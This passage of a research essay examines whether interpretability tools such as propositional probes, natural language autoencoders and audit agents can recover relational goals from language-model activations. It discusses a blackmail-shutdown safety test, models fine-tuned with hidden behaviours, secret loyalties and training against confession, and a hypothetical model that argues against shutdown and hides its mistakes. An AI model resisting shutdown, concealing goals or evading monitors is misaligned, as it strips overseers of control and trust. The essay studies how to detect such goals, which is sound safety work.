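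Qwen showed hardly any damage. The researchers also count Gemma-3-12B as unaffected, but the evidence there is unclear. At the person's name, the extra damage to its role answers was 27.3 points, almost the same as in the larger model. The researchers set this result aside because the two questions weren't equally difficult for that model, and removing random directions did some damage too. So the ablation clearly harmed binding in one of the three models, and a better-matched test might find that it harms a second. The affected model is the only one the paper describes as instruction-tuned, and it is larger than the other Gemma, so either difference could be responsible.

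Removing the workspace can damage an ability even when a probe finds very little about roles there. This may be because the model uses the person's identity from the workspace to connect that person with a role stored elsewhere.

The paper says that the model computes roles with representations outside the workspace. Its probes show that the role information is there, but none of its experiments edits that information to see whether the answers change. It suggests a suitable test: copying the activation from "The lawyer treated the doctor" into the model while it reads "The doctor treated the lawyer". If the model then named the lawyer as the one who gave treatment, it would be using what the copied activation contained.

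### Readouts that produce propositions

Roles outside the workspace could still be readable with a tool designed to find them. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) decodes logical propositions from a model's activations. For the input "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the method gives WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

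Earlier researchers had trained probes for whole propositions, such as whether a chest contains a key. As Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, that approach finds only propositions that the researcher has anticipated. It also needs a separate probe for every combination of name and occupation. The newer method builds each proposition from parts:

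1. One set of probes recognises names and another recognises occupations.
2. The activations at those words are projected onto a *binding subspace*, in which words that belong together are similar.
3. The method pairs each name with the most similar occupation.

Suppose that *Greg* and *nurse* both become (1, 0) in this subspace, while *Laura* and *physicist* become (0, 1). The inner product of *Greg* is then 1 with *nurse* and 0 with *physicist*, so Greg must be the nurse. These vectors don't have to encode anything else about the words, and *Greg* and *physicist* could share a vector in another text.

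Feng and colleagues tested these pairings. They trained the probes on simple templates, and the method still worked when they rewrote the texts as short stories or translated them into Spanish. They also tried three situations in which the model's answers misrepresented the text, because of instructions planted in the input, a hidden trigger from training, or gender bias. The propositions decoded by the probes remained faithful to the text in these situations, which is encouraging for monitoring.

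*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) addresses the same task with a different subspace. One of its examples implies that a CEO is a woman, so a reader that relied on stereotypes would wrongly pair the CEO with *male*. The paper also reports that the subspace shifts position in a consistent way from one context to another, so a monitor would have to correct for the shift.

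These tests identify who has which property, which is easier than identifying who deceives whom. In WorksAs(Greg, nurse), the name probe settles which word goes first, because "nurse" can't be the person's name. In Deceives(model, user), either participant could go first. Similarity doesn't settle the order, because the inner product of *model* with *user* is the same as that of *user* with *model*. Even if the two words were perfectly bound to each other, the method would need a further signal that distinguishes agents from patients to identify the deceiver. The published tests with occupations and countries don't show whether the binding subspace contains such a signal.

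The method also works in a *closed world*, with a fixed list of relations and possible fillers. If the list doesn't include deception, the method can't identify it.

### Readouts that write sentences

Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, have no fixed list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to work together. The first, the *verbalizer*, receives an activation h and writes a text z. The second, the *reconstructor*, receives only the text and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the squared distance between the two,

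‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The finished systems account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. To make it readable, the researchers first train both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The resulting explanations are often useful. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, its NLA explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

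An explanation can also contain a relation. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. The NLA described the model as thinking "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Here the model is the target of the manipulation, which a list containing *manipulate* would not show.

The published evaluations do not appear to show whether an explanation gets the roles the right way round. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations mention testing more often when the model has more reason to suspect a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that some internal state therefore tracks the difference between tests and real use. But an explanation saying that the model planned to manipulate its testers would also have counted as awareness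 of a test. The other evaluations concern things like a user's gender or occupation, and do not appear to include sentences that differ only in who does what. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether explanations reveal an essay writer's native language, which is also a property of one person.

English grammar makes an untested readout look more informative than it is. A sentence with "deceive" normally needs a subject and an object. If the activation contained only a bag of concepts, the verbalizer would still have to put *model* or *user* first. Either order would read equally well, and the verbalizer would probably produce whichever was more common in its training data.

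Training may do little to correct this. Suppose that the activation is m + d when the model deceives the user and m − d when the user deceives the model, and that both are equally common. The verbalizer states the right roles with probability p. When the text says that the model is the deceiver, the reconstructor produces m + kd, and otherwise m − kd. The average squared error is

[p(1 − k)² + (1 − p)(1 + k)²] ‖d‖²,

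which is smallest when k = 2p − 1. If the verbalizer guesses, p is one half and k is 0, so the reconstructor learns to ignore the roles. The verbalizer then gains nothing by getting them right. If it always gets them wrong, p is 0 and k is −1. The reconstructor reverses every statement and recovers the activation perfectly, so a false sentence earns the highest possible reward.

Training on summaries makes a consistent reversal unlikely, because both parts start out using words with roughly their ordinary meanings. A more likely problem is that the verbalizer guesses the roles. If d accounts for 1 per cent of the variation in the activations, a verbalizer that always states the right roles improves the reconstruction by only one percentage point over one that guesses. A system that leaves 20 to 40 per cent of the variation unexplained could easily miss so small an improvement.

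Some evidence suggests that an explanation can allow an activation to be reconstructed well without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar system by Chalnev, whose explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave NLAs activations made by adding and subtracting words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The explanations mostly named the word that the sum was meant to produce but rarely the word that had been subtracted, so they identified the resulting concept without describing how its parts were combined.

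Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs are more reliable about themes than about details. An explanation of a text on Korean history might correctly mention a dynasty and then name a source that the text never cites. They advise readers to trust themes, especially when the same claim recurs at several tokens. That advice is of limited use for relational goals, because "the model deceives the user" and "the user deceives the model" share a theme and differ only in a detail, who deceives whom. A mistake about roles could also recur at every token if the verbalizer always defaults to the same expected roles.

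Their causal experiments have a similar gap. They changed *rabbit* to *mouse* in an explanation and used the reconstructor to turn the change into an edit of the model's activations. The model then often ended its rhyme with "mouse" or "house". Another edit changed *reward* to *penalty*. Both edits replace one concept with another. Testing roles would require an edit that swaps the subject and object but keeps all the concepts.

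The necessary tests would be fairly simple. Dawlah and colleagues suggest comparing their results with an NLA for Gemma-3-27B-IT, which could show whether its explanations distinguish the doctor who treats from the doctor who is treated. Researchers could also swap the roles in a correct explanation and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already do something similar when they paraphrase explanations or translate them into French, which hardly affects the reconstruction. If swapping the model and the user made as little difference, the reconstructor would not be using the information about who deceives whom, and training would not reward the verbalizer for getting it right.

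## From a decoded proposition to a goal

Suppose a monitor decodes "the model protects the user" from a language model's activations and gets every role right. The model may have the goal of protecting its user, but it may also be summarising a story about a robot bodyguard or predicting what another model will do. To conclude that it has the goal, we need four premises:

1. *Relation.* The activations represent who protects whom, and not only protection, a model and a user.
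2. *Roles.* The reader knows what in the activations marks the protector and what marks the protected.
3. *Attitude.* The proposition works as a goal in this model, and not as a belief, a prediction or a quotation.
4. *Persistence.* The model keeps the goal from one situation to the next.

Experiments on sentences support the premise about relations. Dawlah and colleagues could tell who treated whom almost perfectly from the full residual stream, and edits to GPT-OSS changed which person an adjective described. The premise about roles has less support, because the experimenters supplied the roles and Dawlah and colleagues' probes did poorly on unfamiliar pairs of people.

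These experiments provide no evidence about attitude or persistence. "The spy helped the poet" was a sentence in a prompt. GPT-OSS did not have to believe it or make it true, and the next prompt contained a different sentence.

### Content and attitude

Belief, desire, intention and supposition are *propositional attitudes*. Each has a proposition as its *content*, and the same content can occur with any of them. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers points out that an AI system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. A system might also believe that banks often deny loans to members of some group, which could be true and worth knowing, or it might have the goal that banks do this.

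To avoid the dispute over whether machines have minds, Chalmers allows *generalised* attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal that it be 70.

The thermostat also suggests a way to tell the two attitudes apart. At 60 degrees, with a goal of 70, the heating is on. If we change the represented temperature to 75, the heating goes off. If we change the goal to 75 instead, the heating stays on and runs for longer. So the content "75 degrees" has opposite effects depending on whether it works as a belief or a goal.

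An experimenter could try the same thing on a language model that protects its user. Inserting "the user is safe" as a belief should make the model do less to protect the user, while inserting it as a goal should make it do more. The test only works if the model is acting on its surroundings, or at least choosing between actions. The edits to GPT-OSS changed its answers about a text or a calculation, so they couldn't show this difference.

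Goals are also harder than beliefs to find with a probe. Chalmers describes two principles that most theories use to explain what a state represents: *information*, or what the state correlates with, and *use*, or what the state leads the system to do. A probe relies on information. A model's belief that the user is safe should usually correlate with the user being safe. But the goal of keeping the user safe may be present whether the user is safe or in danger, so we have to identify it mainly by its use.

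### Thought logging and its obstacles

Chalmers calls his programme *propositional interpretability*. Its central challenge is *thought logging*, building a system that uses the facts about a network's computation to list the network's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Each entry gives an attitude and its content. The log could never be complete, because anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes "that thing or something else" for endlessly many alternatives. Chalmers suggests limiting it to the attitudes that are active or most significant.

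He finds obstacles in each of the current methods:

| Method | What it can provide | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing, which damages a computation and restores parts of it | The layers that produce a known fact | Covers one anticipated fact at a time, and results depend on the wording |
| Probes | Propositions such as "there is a black stone on e4" | Need examples whose truth the researcher already knows |
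| Sparse autoencoders | A list of active features, without labels | Don't show how concepts combine, or clearly identify goals |
| Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer | Goals and judgements in ordinary sentences | May be false or leave out important attitudes |

The need for known examples is a particular problem for goals. To train a probe for "the model has the goal of protecting the user", a researcher would have to label each model by whether it has that goal, which is what the researcher wanted to use the probe to find out.

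Chalmers also says that we have no complete theory of what gives a state its content, and that a sophisticated system could find ways to evade thought logging. He expects progress to take decades but thinks even a partial log would be useful.

### Two small networks without separate beliefs

The chess log depends on a network having a distinct state for each entry. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some networks don't have such states. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* describes their argument as the most widely debated one from connectionism to eliminativism, the view that beliefs and desires don't exist.

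Ramsey, Stich and Garon begin with common sense, which treats beliefs and desires as separate states that have meanings and cause behaviour, a view they call *propositional modularity*. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice may want to go to her office both to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, but common sense allows that on a given day only one of these desires made her go.

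Ramsey and colleagues built Network A, which had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Half of the input units encoded an animal and the other half a property. They trained it on ten true propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs", until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

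The network has 68 connections and five biases, which are numbers added to the units' totals. No single connection or bias stores the proposition that dogs have fur. Each one helps encode many propositions, so Ramsey and colleagues think it makes no sense to ask whether the network used a particular proposition on a particular occasion.

Network B was the same except that it was also trained on a seventeenth proposition, "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed in many places, but none of the differences corresponded to the added proposition. Ramsey and colleagues also infer that networks that store "Dogs have fur" may have nothing in common that a connectionist theory could describe, whereas in common-sense psychology everyone who believes that dogs have fur is alike in that respect.

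They conclude that if networks like these are the right account of human memory, then beliefs, like phlogiston, do not exist. They take no position on whether such networks are the right account, and expect that Fodor and Pylyshyn might welcome the argument as a reason to reject connectionism.

### Looking for separate states

The comparison of the two networks is weaker evidence than it seems. Networks that learn the same propositions from different random starting weights also tend to differ throughout, so widespread differences don't rule out that something corresponds to the added proposition.

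A memory can also be separable even if every weight contributes to every memory. Suppose that a unit with two weights has to output 2 for the input (1, 1) and 4 for the input (1, −1). The weights (3, −1) do this, because 3 − 1 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4. Neither weight belongs to just one of the memories. But we can write

(3, −1) = (1, 1) + (2, −2),

where (1, 1) gives 2 for the input (1, 1) and 0 for the other input, while (2, −2) gives 0 for (1, 1) and 4 for the other. Subtracting (1, 1) from the weights changes both of them but erases only one memory. Networks A and B have hidden units, so nothing guarantees that their memories separate so neatly.

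Ramsey and colleagues accept that a hidden code of this kind would seriously undermine their argument, but they leave it to their critics to find one. Later work on language models provides some evidence of one. Chalmers describes a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and others found a middle layer of GPT-J that was important for producing "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in". When they adjusted that layer to produce "Rome", the model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as if a single belief had been changed. But the edited model still didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit seems to have changed what the model associates with the tower but not what it associates with Rome.

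That limitation would matter for a relational goal. A model edited to answer "the auditor" when asked whom it protects might still give its old answer when asked who protects the auditor.

Other critics looked for beliefs in the activations. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units have activations of (21, 75, 73, 12), out of a maximum of 100. That pattern is a distinct state, so perhaps it is the belief. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last, whereas an activation pattern disappears with the next input. For example, you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though you may not have thought about it today.

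One could then identify the belief with the network's disposition to produce the pattern, which lasts as long as the weights do. Ramsey and colleagues reply that dispositions can't play separate parts in a particular inference. Suppose Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train isn't running, and either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. Common sense assumes that he may have used one belief and not the other. Ramsey and colleagues see no way to make that distinction between two dispositions that depend on the same weights. Some philosophers instead deny that common sense makes any claim about how a mind stores its beliefs.

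The activation reply is more useful for monitoring a network than Ramsey and colleagues allow, because monitoring doesn't require an account of what a belief is, which the reply fails to give. If both of Clouseau's beliefs were active in a language model and a researcher knew how the model encoded them, the researcher could remove each in turn and see whether the model still accused the butler. The activations at one moment can hold several propositions, so a single pattern need not stand for a single belief. But the reply helps only with beliefs that are active at the time.

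### Lasting goals

Chalmers distinguishes *occurrent* attitudes, which are active now and which a network would encode in its activations, from *dispositional* ones, which are usually inactive and which it would encode in its weights. A lasting goal is dispositional most of the time. Suppose a model has the goal that its user protect it from being switched off. While the model helps with a recipe, its activations may contain no trace of this goal. Checking a thousand such conversations and finding no trace would therefore provide very little evidence about what the model would do if someone tried to switch it off.

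The weights might also produce goal-directed behaviour without producing a representation of the goal. A model could have learned separate habits of arguing against shutdown, flattering its operators and hiding its mistakes. Together, these could look like a goal of self-preservation, but no activation would represent "the user protects the model". Chalmers makes a similar point about a feature that researchers labelled "sycophancy", which is that a model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy.

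Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning leaves a trace even when its subject hasn't come up. Blasi Núñez and colleagues studied models that others had fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and used a natural language autoencoder to describe the difference. For most of the models, the descriptions revealed the word. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so their activations couldn't depend on what the user wrote.

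This result may not carry over to goals that a model acquires in ordinary training. The method needs an earlier version of the model that lacks the goal, and the fine-tuning had a single narrow purpose. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that an older method based on activation differences works less well when developers mix unrelated data into the fine-tuning data.

To test whether a goal persists, one would have to put the model in many situations where the goal should matter and check that the same proposition becomes active, with the same roles and the same effect on behaviour.

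### A goal with a proposition inside it

Many goals concern what other people think or do. Take "the model wants the user to trust the developer". If we count the one who trusts as an agent and the one who is trusted as a patient, and give each verb a role of its own, a tensor product for this sentence would be

T = wants ⊗ verb + model ⊗ agent + (trusts ⊗ verb + user ⊗ agent + developer ⊗ patient) ⊗ content.

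A reader has to recover six bindings, and a mistake about any of them changes the apparent goal:

| Binding | Possible mistake | What the reader would report |
|---|---|---|
| *wants* as the outer verb | *believes* | The model believes that the user trusts the developer, which is no goal at all |
| *model* as the one who wants | *developer* | The developer wants the user's trust, which is the company's goal |
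| the inner proposition as the content of the wanting | treated as a separate statement | The user trusts the developer, and the model wants something unknown |
| *trusts* as the inner verb | *distrusts* | The model wants to turn the user against the developer |
| *user* as the one who trusts | *auditor* | The model wants to influence an inspection |
| *developer* as the one who is trusted | *model* | The model wants the user to trust it |

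If a reader recovered each binding correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all six of the goal's bindings right only about 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74).

A reader could also find all the right concepts and arrange them wrongly. The model, the user and the developer can fill the roles of wanting, trusting and being trusted in six ways, and all six make sense. "The developer wants the user to trust the model" could come from a marketing plan, and "the user wants the model to trust the developer" could be a reasonable request. The tests on doctors and nurses involved only two people at a time, and Dawlah and colleagues list multi-party planning among the things they haven't tested.

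Even if we read the words perfectly, we still don't know who "the developer" is. It could be the company that trained the model or a programmer who built an app with it. Chalmers notes that on the most popular theories, what a state refers to depends partly on the system's surroundings, so the activations alone might not determine which one is meant.

A model can want the user to trust the developer without representing itself as wanting anything, just as a thermostat doesn't represent its own goal as a goal. Its activations would then contain only "the user trusts the developer", without the outer part of the sentence, and the wanting would consist in how the model used that proposition. A monitor might also decode all six bindings because the model was reading a newspaper article that falsely accused it of having this goal.

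### Models with known objectives

Researchers can get around the lack of labelled goals by training an objective into a model and checking whether an auditor can find it. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, but their tests didn't require the auditor to recover relational structure from the model's internal state.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gave AI agents information about how fine-tuning had changed a model's activations. These agents identified what the model had learned much better than agents that could only talk to it. In one case, an agent earned the top score only if it said that the model had learned to love a particular thing, such as cats. That is a relation, but its roles are easy to guess because the reverse, that cats had learned to love the model, is implausible.

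*Activation Oracles* (2025) trained a language model to answer questions about activations. Given the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on an innocuous prompt, it correctly identified that the fine-tuning data had contained risky financial advice. An auditor could also ask it who wants whom to trust whom. But the published tests concern things like secret words, the user's gender and the topic of the training data, none of which has a reversed version that an auditor could confuse with the original.

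*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports interventions on two models trained to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, to advocate Ptolemy's epicycles and to bring up the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Suppressing features associated with each objective stopped the behaviour completely. Suppressing them only while the model processed the prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength, so the relevant activations apparently arose as the model wrote its answer. These results show that the features matter for the behaviour, but not that any of them represents a goal, since a model that could no longer represent the mousse would also stop recommending it.

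*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has the most varied collection. It contains 56 versions of a Llama model, one for each combination of fourteen hidden behaviours, two methods of instilling the behaviour and two methods of training the model not to confess it. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model using various tools and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if another language model judged that any guess captured the behaviour.

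Some of these behaviours are relational. One model "secretly wants user to become attached", and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. The investigator often identified the first behaviour through ordinary conversation but rarely detected the favouritism that way. No tool that examined the model's internal state helped, but having the model write messages as if it were the user did. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, so the investigator tested how it treated them and discovered the bias in 29 of 32 runs on models with the weaker form of training against confession.

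The scoring doesn't separately test whether an investigator knows the roles. An investigator allowed ten guesses could include both that the model wants the user to become attached and that the user wants the model to become attached, and still succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours added by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that arise in other ways.

A better test would use pairs of models with reversed objectives. One model's objective would be for the user to trust the developer, and the other's would be for the developer to trust the user. Researchers would match word frequencies across the two training sets and examine the models on prompts where they behaved alike. An auditor who could use the activations to tell the models apart would have recovered some relational structure, since a list of concepts would not distinguish them.

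### Reading goals from behaviour

Decoding a model's goals from its vectors may seem misplaced if its behaviour is a better guide to them. Willard Quine and Donald Davidson held that an interpreter should work from behaviour, and Daniel Dennett later developed a related view. Roughly, the principle is that a system wants something if it acts in ways that would bring it about, given what it believes. On this view, we learn who protects whom in the model's goal by watching whom the model protects, and we don't need to know how its vectors encode the relation.

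The audit results give this view some support. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, the investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with conversation alone. The best tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models but made the investigator slightly less successful on those with the stronger training against confession. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable one might use the same tools better.

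However, auditors can observe behaviour only in the situations they think to test. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that behavioural audits rarely detected a hidden loyalty unless the auditors already knew whom it favoured. Different goals can also produce the same behaviour in every situation anyone has tried.

A defender of the behavioural view can answer that a goal consists in what a system *would* do in every situation, including those nobody has tried. That may be right, and the test for telling a goal from a belief also depends on what a system does after an edit. But an auditor who accepts this view still has to decide which situations to try, and can sometimes use internal evidence to do so.

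One of the *AuditBench* models was hostile to AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific legislation. In one version of this model, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which are little more than a bag of concepts. These features led the investigator to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers showed that it was criticising the regulators, rather than the other way round.
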